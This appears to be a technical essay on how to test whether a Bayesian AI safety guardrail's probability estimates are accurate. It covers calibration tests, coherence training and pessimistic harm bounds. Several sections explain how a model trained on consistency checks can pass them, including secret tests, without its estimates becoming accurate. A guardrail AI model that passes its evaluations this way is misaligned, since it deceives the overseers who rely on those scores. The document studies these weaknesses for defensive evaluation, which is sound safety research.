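One simulated case isn't enough to test a program. If a tester tosses a fair coin ten times and happens to get nine heads, a correct program will report that the coin is probably biased, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the program is broken. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains, Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, and not for any single true value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore average over the whole prior. For the coin, their procedure has five steps:

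1. Draw a bias from the prior. This is the real bias of the simulated coin.
2. Simulate ten tosses of a coin with that bias.
3. Give the tosses to the program, and have it draw L values from its posterior for the bias.
4. Count how many of the L values are below the real bias. This count is the rank, a number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat with many new coins and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program samples from the exact posterior, the real bias and the L sampled values all come from the same distribution given the tosses, so the real bias is equally likely to take any rank when the tester sorts them. With L = 9 and 1,000 coins, each of the ten ranks should come up about 100 times.

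The shape of the histogram shows what kind of error the program makes. If its posteriors are too narrow, the real bias often lies below or above all the samples, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks form a hump in the middle. If the samples tend to be too low, high ranks are too common. A pile-up at both ends would be the most worrying for a guardrail, because it is a sign of overconfidence.

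### A program that ignores the data

A program that ignores the tosses and draws its samples from the prior will pass this test. The real bias also came from the prior, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the samples.

A coverage test has the same weakness. It checks whether a program's 95% probability regions contain the true value in 95% of simulations. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that an estimator that returns the prior has perfect coverage, although it has learned nothing from the data. Bengio and colleagues also want measures that go beyond average calibration.

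Sorting the simulations by their data reveals the fault. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so about 91 of 1,000 coins will land heads nine times. The real biases of those coins average 0.83, so a sample from the prior has, on average, a 0.83 chance of falling below the real bias. The average rank of the real bias among nine such samples is therefore 9 × 0.83 = 7.5 instead of 4.5.

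This is easy for a coin because the number of heads contains all the relevant information. If the data are images or log files, the tester has to choose what to look at. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines this choice and concludes that it affects how sensitive the check is.

Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, use distances instead of ranks. The tester picks a reference point and computes the fraction of the program's samples that are closer to it than the true value is. If the posterior is exact, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They also prove that, for continuous posteriors, the approximation equals the exact posterior if coverage is correct for every rule for choosing the reference point from the data.

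They tried the method on an estimator that returned the prior even after 50 precise measurements of an unknown quantity. The estimator passed both the ordinary coverage test and the new test with random reference points, but it failed the new test when they placed the reference point near the first measurement. In a simulated astronomy problem with 256 unknowns, the new test distinguished an exact method from a slightly biased one. But the theorem requires correct coverage for every way of choosing reference points, and a real test tries only a few. A pass therefore rules out only the errors that those choices would have revealed.

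A program might also be accurate for most data and wrong for the data a scientist has. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts simulation-based calibration to check the program conditional on the observed data, instead of averaging over all datasets plausible under the prior. A guardrail would need the same kind of check, because its accuracy on the action it is evaluating matters more than its accuracy on typical queries.

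### Overconfidence in scientific inference

Hermans and colleagues ran coverage tests on the main methods for simulation-based inference, which is used when scientists can simulate data but can't write down its probability. Their seven benchmarks included models of epidemics, predators and prey, and colliding black holes. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from.

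Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but even large numbers did not guarantee that it would go away. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently gave better coverage than a typical single network, though the averages were still sometimes overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should care more about the direction of an approximation's error than about its distance from the exact posterior. In one of their examples, an overconfident and an overcautious approximation are equally easy to distinguish from the exact posterior, but only the overconfident one would lead a scientist to reject plausible values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument that perfect approximation isn't feasible and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal. LawZero's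 epistemic caution is a similar goal, and these results show that networks trained to approximate the posterior don't automatically achieve that caution.

In amortised inference, developers train one network on many simulated datasets, and it can then produce a posterior for any new dataset without further training. A non-amortised method starts again for every dataset, so testing one on the common benchmarks took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for an amortised method.

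The Predictor would be amortised over queries and their contexts, but not over its n training records, which are part of the definition of P_n. To run simulation-based calibration on the whole system, developers would have to draw artificial worlds from the prior, generate training records in each, and train a new Predictor every time. Even then, they would be testing the training procedure and not the Predictor they intend to use, as Hermans and colleagues note about non-amortised methods. Worlds drawn from a prior that favours short programs would also probably look nothing like a company's servers.

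### Networks trained to imitate Bayes

Amortised prediction is easier to test, because a tester can give one trained network thousands of small worlds in its context. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks for this kind of prediction. To train one, a developer repeatedly draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset D from it, hides one label y, and trains the network to predict that label from the rest. If p is the exact Bayesian prediction for an input x and q is the network's, then

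E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] + E[H(p)].

The left-hand side is the training loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are equal. H(p) is the entropy of the exact prediction, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian. The network can't change H(p), so reducing the loss brings its prediction closer to the exact one.

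Müller and colleagues tested this with Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which the exact posterior has a formula. In their plots, the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training datasets.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, repeated the comparison on a harder problem, with realistic tables of data whose labels came from a random neural network. No formula gives the exact answer for this problem, so they used a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, as the reference. The reference predicted slightly better than the trained network, mainly because of a small share of inputs, which they believe are rare under the prior.

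This pattern follows from the training loss, which weights each error by how often it occurs. An error of 1 nat (a unit of log loss) on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 nats to the average. Fixing errors on unusual actions therefore barely lowers the loss, even though a guardrail would need accuracy most on those actions.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) test transformers on small tasks whose posteriors can be computed exactly, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one task, a random one-to-one mapping connects 20 symbols to 20 others, and the network is given some of the pairs and predicts the output for the next symbol. The exact posterior gives equal probability to every output not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so a network can't memorise them. On average, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions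 was within 0.003 bits of the exact value. In another task, the network tracked a hidden state that changed at random, and the error was 0.000075 bits.

Comparing entropy alone is an incomplete check, because a predictor that returns 0.1 where the exact answer is 0.9 still has the right entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions, and found an average divergence below 0.001 nats in both of these worlds.

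Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, had the network infer what kind of rule had produced the data. Half of the functions were arbitrary one-to-one mappings of the numbers 0 to 15, and half were rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around after 15. The first three input-output pairs from an arbitrary mapping fit a rotation with probability 1/15 × 1/14 = 1/210. After three pairs that fit, the posterior probability of a rotation is therefore 210/211, or 0.995, and the next output implied by the rotation has a probability of 0.996.

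In a second version, the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed from sequence to sequence, and began each sequence with a key to them. The exact posterior is the same in both versions. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

| Parameters in the network | Ordinary numbers | Symbols with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
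| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 316 million | not reported | 1.17 |

With changing symbols, the networks learned to rule out used outputs but not to recognise rotations. After three pairs, a network that only rules out used outputs gives each of the 13 remaining outputs a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. These probabilities are coherent, and also calibrated, because exactly one of the 13 outputs is right each time. But the probability the network gives to the output that a rotation implies is 0.92 below the exact posterior.

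The networks could learn the separate steps. One trained only to read the key did so with 100% accuracy, but one trained to read the key and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time. When the symbols had arbitrary but fixed meanings, the entropy error was only 0.009 bits. The networks therefore seem to have difficulty combining the two steps in one pass. A system that writes down intermediate results might avoid this difficulty, which is one reason to be cautious about assuming that a Predictor with an Explainer would fail in the same way.

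Dalal and colleagues also tested five commercial language models on a related task, in which a function either swaps numbers in pairs or maps them arbitrarily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error of the five, at 0.55 bits, but the highest error in the implied probability of the swapping rule, at 0.50. A small network trained for the task had errors of 0.011 bits and 0.004 respectively. The commercial models are no longer current, and the researchers had to estimate their probabilities from a few samples or partial outputs. Still, the results show that a model can have a relatively low entropy error and inaccurate probabilities, so a tester should compare the probabilities themselves.

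### Posteriors over causal graphs

The Scientist AI's prior is over causal models, so experiments that recover a posterior over causal graphs are closer to its design. Such a graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, a group that included Bengio, proposed to approximate the posterior with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds a graph one arrow at a time. Training adjusts its choices until the probability of finishing with a graph G is proportional to

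P(data | G) × P(G),

which is the posterior probability of G up to a constant. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a later thesis, explains that the method suits this problem because a graph is a discrete object that naturally breaks down into arrows.

With five variables there are 29,281 possible directed graphs without cycles. A tester can compute the exact posterior of each one and compare it with how often the network produces that graph. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸, far too many to list. The tester can still check the ratio of any two graphs' posteriors, because the unknown normalizing constant cancels. But this check can miss graphs that the network never produces. If those graphs hold half of the posterior probability, the ratios among the remaining graphs can all be exact while each of their probabilities is twice what it should be.

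### How the gap shrinks

Hülskamp and colleagues split the approximation gap into three parts. Estimation error comes from training on a limited number of datasets, approximation error from the limits of the network's design, and optimisation error from training that doesn't find the best available weights. In their experiments, estimation error fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of training datasets.

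The loss here is log loss. For a small error d in a probability near one half, the extra loss is about 2d², so the error in the probability falls only as 1/√M, and reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data. *Energy-based Transport for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) also found errors consistent with 1/√N for N training samples, using a different kind of approximator with a fixed design.

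The other two parts did not disappear so reliably. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks separately and compared their answers. For one design, the share of test points that two networks labeled differently fell quickly at first, but then only from 9.1% to 7.6% as the researchers added much more data. Making the network six times as large reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Disagreement between networks, like the difference between a quick and a slow answer, puts a lower limit on the approximation gap without requiring the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the average error of a group of networks equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a term that depends on how much they disagree. Averaging removes the second term, but the error the networks share remains and can't be detected without a reference.

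Shared errors can be large. In another task, Dalal and colleagues trained eight networks with different random seeds to recognise functions that multiply by one number and add another. All eight failed. Their entropy error averaged 1.12 bits and varied by only about 0.02 bits from one network to another. The networks had probably all learned the same incomplete method, so comparing their answers would have revealed little of the error.

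More sampling at run time reduces only the random part of the error. If a single sampled set of intermediate statements gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 independent sets has a standard deviation of 0.01. But this average converges to the value implied by the network's own probabilities, so errors in those probabilities remain. The average can also miss a decisive possibility, because one that appears in 1 of 1,000 samples will be absent from about 90% of batches of 100.

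### Can the curves be extrapolated?

The results for rotations show that gains from scaling can slow even where scaling works. With ordinary numbers, going from 2.8 million to 25 million parameters reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.008 bits. If the same power law had continued, the error at 152 million parameters would have been about 0.0009 bits, but it was 0.005. With changing symbols, a network 112 times larger had an error only 9% smaller. At that rate, halving the error would take a network more than 10¹⁵ times larger.

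Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. In one run with ordinary numbers, the smallest network made no progress on rotations for 80,000 training steps and then learned to recognise them quite suddenly, so a developer who stopped at step 70,000 would have seen a flat curve.

A model that does well within the range of its training data may do poorly outside it. Agarwal and colleagues trained their hidden-state network on sequences of 20 observations, then tested it on sequences of 50. Its entropy error rose from 0.000075 to 0.029 bits, which is still small. A version without attention in its last two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 1.79 bits at length 50, where the largest possible entropy was about 2.3 bits.

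For open-ended questions in natural language, testers can't draw such a curve, because every point on it requires P_n. Developers can measure the training loss, but it is the sum of the approximation gap and the uncertainty in P_n, and nobody knows how large that uncertainty is. If the loss levels off, the Predictor may be close to P_n, or it may have stopped improving while still far from it. With changing symbols, a network with 25 million parameters made no progress between step 10,000 and step 500,000, although it was still far from the exact posterior.

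Results from small worlds therefore show only that training can bring a network very close to the posterior when it can learn the necessary calculation and similar cases are common in training. The existing curves don't give a value of δ for questions about harm, and a tester can't easily know in advance which of those questions need a calculation the network hasn't learned.

### Questions with provable answers

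Questions about mathematics and code fall between toy worlds and open-ended questions. When known axioms or the code in the query determine whether a statement is true, P_n is 0 or 1, and a proof or a run of the program shows which. The squared error against the answer then equals the squared approximation gap, so the error can't come from a bad prior.

Suppose a tester collects 100 scripts with full descriptions of the servers they will run on, then runs each on a copy of its server and finds that 30 delete customer records. A Predictor that can't follow the code and returns 0.3 for every script is calibrated, but its average distance from P_n is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. It does avoid confident errors, which the tester can measure separately by counting how often the Predictor returns less than 0.05 for a script that deletes records.

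A tester can also use such questions to plot a scaling curve on realistic material, making the scripts longer or the arithmetic deeper to see where the errors jump, which may happen abruptly. For Dalal and colleagues' smallest network, the entropy error was 0.12 bits when the rule added a number, but 1.11 bits when it multiplied by one number and added another. Factoring is again a convenient source of hard questions, because a tester who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product.

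A test with only true and false statements doesn't check intermediate probabilities, but a tester can add questions that do. The tester could specify in the query that the server has one of 1,024 listed configurations, all equally likely. If the script deletes records in 164 of them, the probability that it deletes records is exactly 164/1,024, or about 0.16. This applies the method of small worlds to real code, much as Potash's questions with exact answers applied it to ordinary language.

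The tester can use only questions that someone can settle, and these may be easier than the ones a guardrail is used for. Many harms also depend on how people react. Running a program can't determine whether an email will persuade an employee to reveal a password, and the Predictor's approximation gap could be much larger on such questions than on questions about code.

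## Training on the consistency rules

Developers can write consistency rules for a group of related questions even when those questions have no exact answers. They can train on these rules as well as test with them, because the penalty for breaking a rule can be calculated without knowing what happened. The Scientist AI's design depends on this kind of training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as "driven by the removal of epistemic inconsistencies". Such training should make the Predictor more coherent, but it also makes a good score on a consistency check weaker evidence that the Predictor's estimates are accurate.

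### From a rule to a training signal

To train on the negation rule, a developer asks the network about an event and about its absence. If the answers are q₁ and q₂, the penalty is

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)².

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the penalty. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.6, the penalty pushes both down equally hard, towards 0.45 and 0.55, whether or not the event happened. For rules that set a limit instead of an exact value, the penalty applies only beyond the limit. For example, Yuan and colleagues penalised their model when it gave a narrower event a higher probability than a wider one that includes it.

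Neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with formal logic, often use a different penalty. They treat the network's answers as independent probabilities and penalise the chance that a rule is broken. Suppose the rule is that if customer records are lost, some records are lost, and the network gives each statement 0.5. The chance of a violation is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the penalty is −log 0.75, or about 0.29, even though the two answers are coherent. The penalty reaches zero only if the first statement gets 0 or the second gets 1, so it pushes the network towards certainty. This may suit training on a fixed list of facts and rules, as Calanzone, Teso and Vergari did with language models in 2024, but not training a Predictor that has to express uncertainty.

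Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, because it is zero exactly when a whole set of answers is coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using it to reward a model for a group of answers at once. Neither paper includes a training experiment.

### Loss as inconsistency

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is never negative and is zero only at the target posterior:

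J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The requirement leaves the formula for J open. For the idea of training by removing inconsistencies, the paper cites earlier work by one of its authors, Oliver Richardson, who represents beliefs as a probabilistic dependency graph. Each node is a variable. Each arrow carries a probability, or a set of conditional probabilities, and a degree of confidence in them. The arrows may contradict each other, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not allow. In the simplest version, the inconsistency of the graph is

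min_μ Σ_a β_a × KL(μ ‖ p_a),

where p_a is the set of probabilities on arrow a, β_a is the confidence in them, and μ is any joint distribution over the variables. For a conditional arrow, the divergence is an average over the conditions, weighted by μ. The inconsistency is thus the smallest total disagreement between the arrows and a single distribution.

The clean-up script gives a small graph with two variables: whether the script points at the live database, and whether customer records will be lost. It has three arrows:

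- one into the first variable, with a probability of 0.25,
- one from the first variable to the second, with probabilities of 0.8 if the script points at the live database and 0.04 if it doesn't,
- one directly into the second variable, with the network's one-step answer of 0.1.

The first two arrows together imply a probability of 0.23 that records will be lost, which contradicts the third. If every arrow has a confidence of 1, the best compromise gives the loss a probability of about 0.154, and the inconsistency is

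−2 log( √(0.23 × 0.1) + √(0.77 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.032.

This is the same formula as the logarithmic measure V for an event and its negation. In both cases, a forecaster has in effect given one event two probabilities.

Ordinary training losses are also special cases of inconsistency. Suppose a graph has one variable, an arrow giving the Predictor's probability q that the variable is true, and an observation, held with unlimited confidence, that it is true. Only a distribution that gives "true" a probability of 1 fits the observation, so the inconsistency is −log q, which is the log loss. A developer can therefore measure errors on the data and contradictions between answers in the same units and add them.

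### Why coherence needs data and a prior

A network can remove the inconsistency of 0.032 by raising its one-step answer to 0.23, or by lowering the probability that the script points at the live database from 0.25 to 0.079, which brings the answer from the longer route down to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the guardrail would block the script after the first change and allow it after the second.

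Data can favour one repair over the other. If a quarter of comparable scripts in the training records point at the live database, answering 0.079 gives an average log loss 0.13 higher than answering 0.25. The second repair would then make the routes consistent with each other but not with the data.

For statements that nobody has observed, the answer also depends on the prior. In the earlier log-file example, once the developer has set the prior to 0.1 and chosen how likely a mention of the live server is for each kind of script, the only answer Bayes' rule allows after such a mention is 0.25.

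The same argument applies at the scale of the Scientist AI. If the developers fix the prior over causal models and what each model predicts, and condition on the n training records, the rules of probability leave P_n as the only coherent set of answers. An objective that included the prior, the models' predictions and the records along with the rules could meet the requirement on J. If it included only the coherence rules, J would be zero for every coherent distribution, just as consistency losses on a model's activations are zero for arbitrary features. Training can also check only a sample of the rules and statements, so even with the right objective, a low measured loss doesn't guarantee a small error on a particular query.

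Training on data without coherence terms is not enough either, at least for ordinary language models. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a collection of texts by two equally prolific writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If the first writes 70% of their texts in a formal style and the second 30%, a perfect predictor of text gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. More data would not change this, because both numbers correctly predict what the text will say and are inconsistent only as answers to whether the claim is true. The Scientist AI's contextualized data are meant to separate the question of what a text will say from the question of whether the claim is true.

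### Correcting answers at run time

Paleka and colleagues tried a method, ArbitrageForecaster, that leaves the network's weights unchanged. It generates a question related to the original one, asks a base model both questions, and replaces the answers with the consistent probabilities that a bettor would choose when betting against them. It can repeat the process on the corrected answers. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions generated from news articles. The first six rows give the average violation V, and lower is better in every row.

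| Measure | No correction | Four rounds on Negation | Four rounds on Paraphrase | Four rounds on ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
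| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation reduced negation violations by a factor of nine, but it doubled violations of the Cond and But rules and made the forecasts less accurate. The corrected forecaster was the least accurate of the four, but a tester who looked only at the negation check would have chosen it.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or the checks it doesn't target. However, correcting for ExpEvidence (the last column) improved every measure in the table. That rule compares a forecast with forecasts conditional on some other event, so the correction may bring in relevant information that the first answer missed. These were preliminary runs on one small model, though, and the method can require many model calls. Using all ten checks would take 49 calls per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴,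 or almost six million. Training could avoid these repeated calls by building the correction into the network.

### Training language models to be coherent

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on real-world facts while penalising it for the profit a bettor could make from its answers. The bets covered statements and their negations, and the same statement in two question formats, one Russian and one English. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and the violation was measured as half the distance between their sum and 1. In the first experiment, the median violation averaged 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the facts.

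Two of the four runs achieved consistency by becoming less truthful. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed in one of two ways, either giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Average accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons was 70%, against 95% for models trained only on the facts.

A second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. The table compares ten runs of this version with ten runs trained only on the facts.

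| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bets and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity violation (rule not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The Brier penalty prevented most of the collapses, but two of the ten runs still did not meet the standard for a stable result that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. With the Brier penalty but without the bets, the negation violation was 0.118, and the profit from the two formats was no lower than after training on the facts alone. Most of the improvement in coherence therefore came from the bets, while the known facts kept the answers in line with the truth.

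Training also reduced violations of transitivity, a rule it did not cover. Under this rule, for example, if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. However, accuracy on chains of such comparisons was no higher than after training on the facts alone, and both differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first experiment, violations of an untrained rule for "and" did not change. So training for coherence can generalise to some new rules, but these results are not evidence that it makes answers to questions involving those rules more accurate.

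Dragonevskiy also found that Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family, had almost no violations within a single question format, even though it wasn't trained for coherence. But it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. A model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent, so part of this result probably reflects overconfidence.

Yuan and colleagues used a similar mixture of objectives to train their model for reconciling related forecasts, giving roughly equal weight to the Brier score, the consistency rules and staying close to the original forecasts. They calculated the Brier score only on the original questions, because the generated ones had no recorded outcomes. The test questions were all newer than the training questions but involved the same three kinds of relation. Violations fell by 82% to 90%, which shows that the model could apply these rules to new questions,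 but not whether it became more coherent in general.

### Training on outcomes instead

Developers can also reward accurate probabilities directly and leave coherence to follow. For a model that gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right, Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 the reward

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by reporting its confidence honestly.

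If a logarithmic score replaced the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0. The Predictor doesn't choose answers, so this problem wouldn't arise, and its developers could use either score.

Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations of the consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues. The model got no reward for consistency alone, so this is better evidence of improvement than a fall in violations after training on the checks themselves.

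### What a pass is worth after training

Suppose half the candidate Predictors are accurate. Accurate ones pass a consistency check 90% of the time, and inaccurate ones 30% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a Predictor is accurate from 50% to 75%. If developers train every candidate on the rule being checked until 99% of each group passes, a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

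Coherence correlates with accuracy in existing language models, but as far as anyone knows, their developers had not trained them on these checks. Coherence is probably weaker evidence of accuracy in the Scientist AI, whose objective penalises incoherence from the start. Comparing a quick answer with a slower one has the same limitation. If training penalises the difference between one-step answers and answers reached through intermediate statements, the two will agree more often, including where both are wrong.

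Training doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure in the same way. If the arbitrage profit is 0.05, at least one answer is 0.05 or more away from P_n, regardless of how the developers trained the Predictor.

### Held-out rules, new questions and secret tests

One remedy is to leave some rules out of training and test on those. The results for transitivity and for Cond show that this can distinguish a general gain in coherence from a narrow one. However, the held-out rule must not follow from the trained ones. For example, the But check requires F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A). If B is "not A", this becomes F(A or not A) = F(A) + F(not A), so a Predictor that satisfies it and gives certain events a probability of 1 also satisfies the negation rule. Holding out negation would then test little more than whether the Predictor can apply a rule it was trained on when that rule is written in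 another form.

Holding out rules also conflicts with the requirement on J. If the developers leave out a rule that the others don't imply, J may be zero for Predictors that break it, in which case P_n is no longer the only minimum. They could instead hold out rules in experimental training runs, measure how far coherence spreads to those rules, and train the final Predictor on all of them. That would be useful evidence about the training procedure, but only indirect evidence about the final Predictor.

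Another remedy is to generate new questions for every test, so that a model cannot pass by memorising particular questions. Potash did this with three families of artificial problems that have exact answers, and a fourth made from real claims rewritten with fictional details so that models could not answer from memory. But Potash published the code, so a developer could generate any number of similar questions for training, and a model could learn the format instead of the reasoning.

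Dragonevskiy repeated the training on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested it with a phrase for negation that had not appeared in training. The median violation rose from 0.0000076 with the familiar phrase to 0.0052 with the new one. That was still far below the 0.126 of a model trained only on the facts, so most of the improvement carried over, but testing only the familiar phrase would have understated the violation almost 700-fold.

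A tester can make the questions less predictable by having a second model search for weaknesses, an approach suggested by Andrews and by Paleka and colleagues. In another of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small network learned to place 75% of its bets on genuine logical relations and 25% on false ones, without being told which were which. But if developers train the Predictor against such an adversary, the tester needs a different one, because the Predictor may have learned to avoid only the weaknesses the first could find.

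Secret test sets also protect against developers selecting a Predictor by its test score, which can inflate the score even if they never train on the questions. Suppose they test 100 equally good versions on the same 500 questions, and each version has an 80% chance of passing each one. If chance affects each version independently, the best will score about 84.5% on average. Bengio and colleagues rule out selecting versions by the consequences of their answers, but not by a consistency score. An outside tester can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, running the Predictor on its own computers, and using each set only once. New sets are much easier to make for consistency checks than for calibration tests, because they don't require new outcomes. But a Predictor trained on a consistency rule can pass secret tests of that rule by applying it to questions it has never seen, so secrecy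 doesn't restore the rule's value as a test.

Training does less to undermine tests that use questions with exact answers. If developers train the Predictor on scripts with known effects and a tester draws new scripts from the same source, the measured error is still the approximation gap for scripts of that kind, which is what the tester wants to measure. But the training makes the result weaker evidence about other kinds of question.

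## Estimating rare harms and setting a safety margin

In the examples so far, the guardrail has blocked an action when a single probability crossed a plain threshold, usually 0.2. For the most serious harms, a risk of one in a thousand may be too high. At that scale, an estimate with a tiny absolute error can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and harmful outcomes are too rare to reveal the error.

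### The worst plausible theory

An ideal Bayesian averages the predictions of many theories about the world, and the average can obscure one theory's prediction of harm. Suppose three theories about a clean-up script fit the data.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

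The products add up to 0.102, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 allows the script, even though the real risk is 0.9 if C is true.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating harm with the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If one of the theories is correct, the highest harm estimate among them can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate, even if we don't know which theory that is. The method also has to take the theories' posteriors into account, since some are more credible than others.

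Their first result assumes that the records are i.i.d., meaning that they are independent and all come from the same distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product in the last column, here C, and uses that theory's harm probability of 0.9. With probability 1, there is a number of records N after which this figure is never below the harm probability under the true theory. The proof is short. Write w for a theory's posterior and h for its harm probability. With enough data, the true theory τ* has a higher posterior than any other. If the guardrail picks the theory τ, then

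w(τ*) h(τ) ≥ w(τ) h(τ) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*),

and dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ) ≥ h(τ*).

The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and the bound can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1. The rival has the larger product, 0.09 against 0.05, so the guardrail uses 0.1 when the true harm probability is 0.5.

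The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption, which is unrealistic for an AI whose actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps all three theories and gives 0.9, while α = 0.2 drops C and gives 0.02. Let η be the chance of failure that the designers accept. If α is smaller than η times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − η the guardrail never underestimates the true theory's harm probability for any action.

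The proof resembles the betting test that rejects a forecaster when the tester's wealth reaches $20. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/η is at most η. So with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's posterior never falls below η times its prior, and the guardrail keeps the theory.

The required α can be extremely small. If the true theory is one of 1,024 equally likely theories and η is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^(−L) for a theory that takes L bits to describe. A true theory of 1,000 bits would then have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and the guardrail would have to keep practically every theory the data had not ruled out. Some of those theories would probably predict harm from almost any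 action.

Both results also require the true theory to have some prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that nobody can check this without verifying the AI's whole model of the world, and that the bound was supposed to make much of that verification unnecessary. The 2024 paper notes that, with i.i.d. records, the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to the truth even if the true theory has no prior probability. But the theory that best predicts the records can still be wrong about a harm they barely cover.

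The bounds also assume exact posteriors. If a network wrongly gives theory C no weight, the average falls from 0.102 to 0.013 and the worst case falls from 0.9 to 0.02, so taking the worst case no longer helps. Bengio calls this a missing mode and considers it the most serious kind of approximation error. Including a false theory, by contrast, mostly makes the guardrail too cautious, and further training can correct slightly inaccurate probabilities. More samples from the network are unlikely to expose a missing theory, because the network almost never proposes it. Bengio suggests using a more exploratory sampler and making sure the AI considers the theories in the scientific literature. The 2024 paper lists correcting approximation errors as an open problem.

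### The exploding bandit

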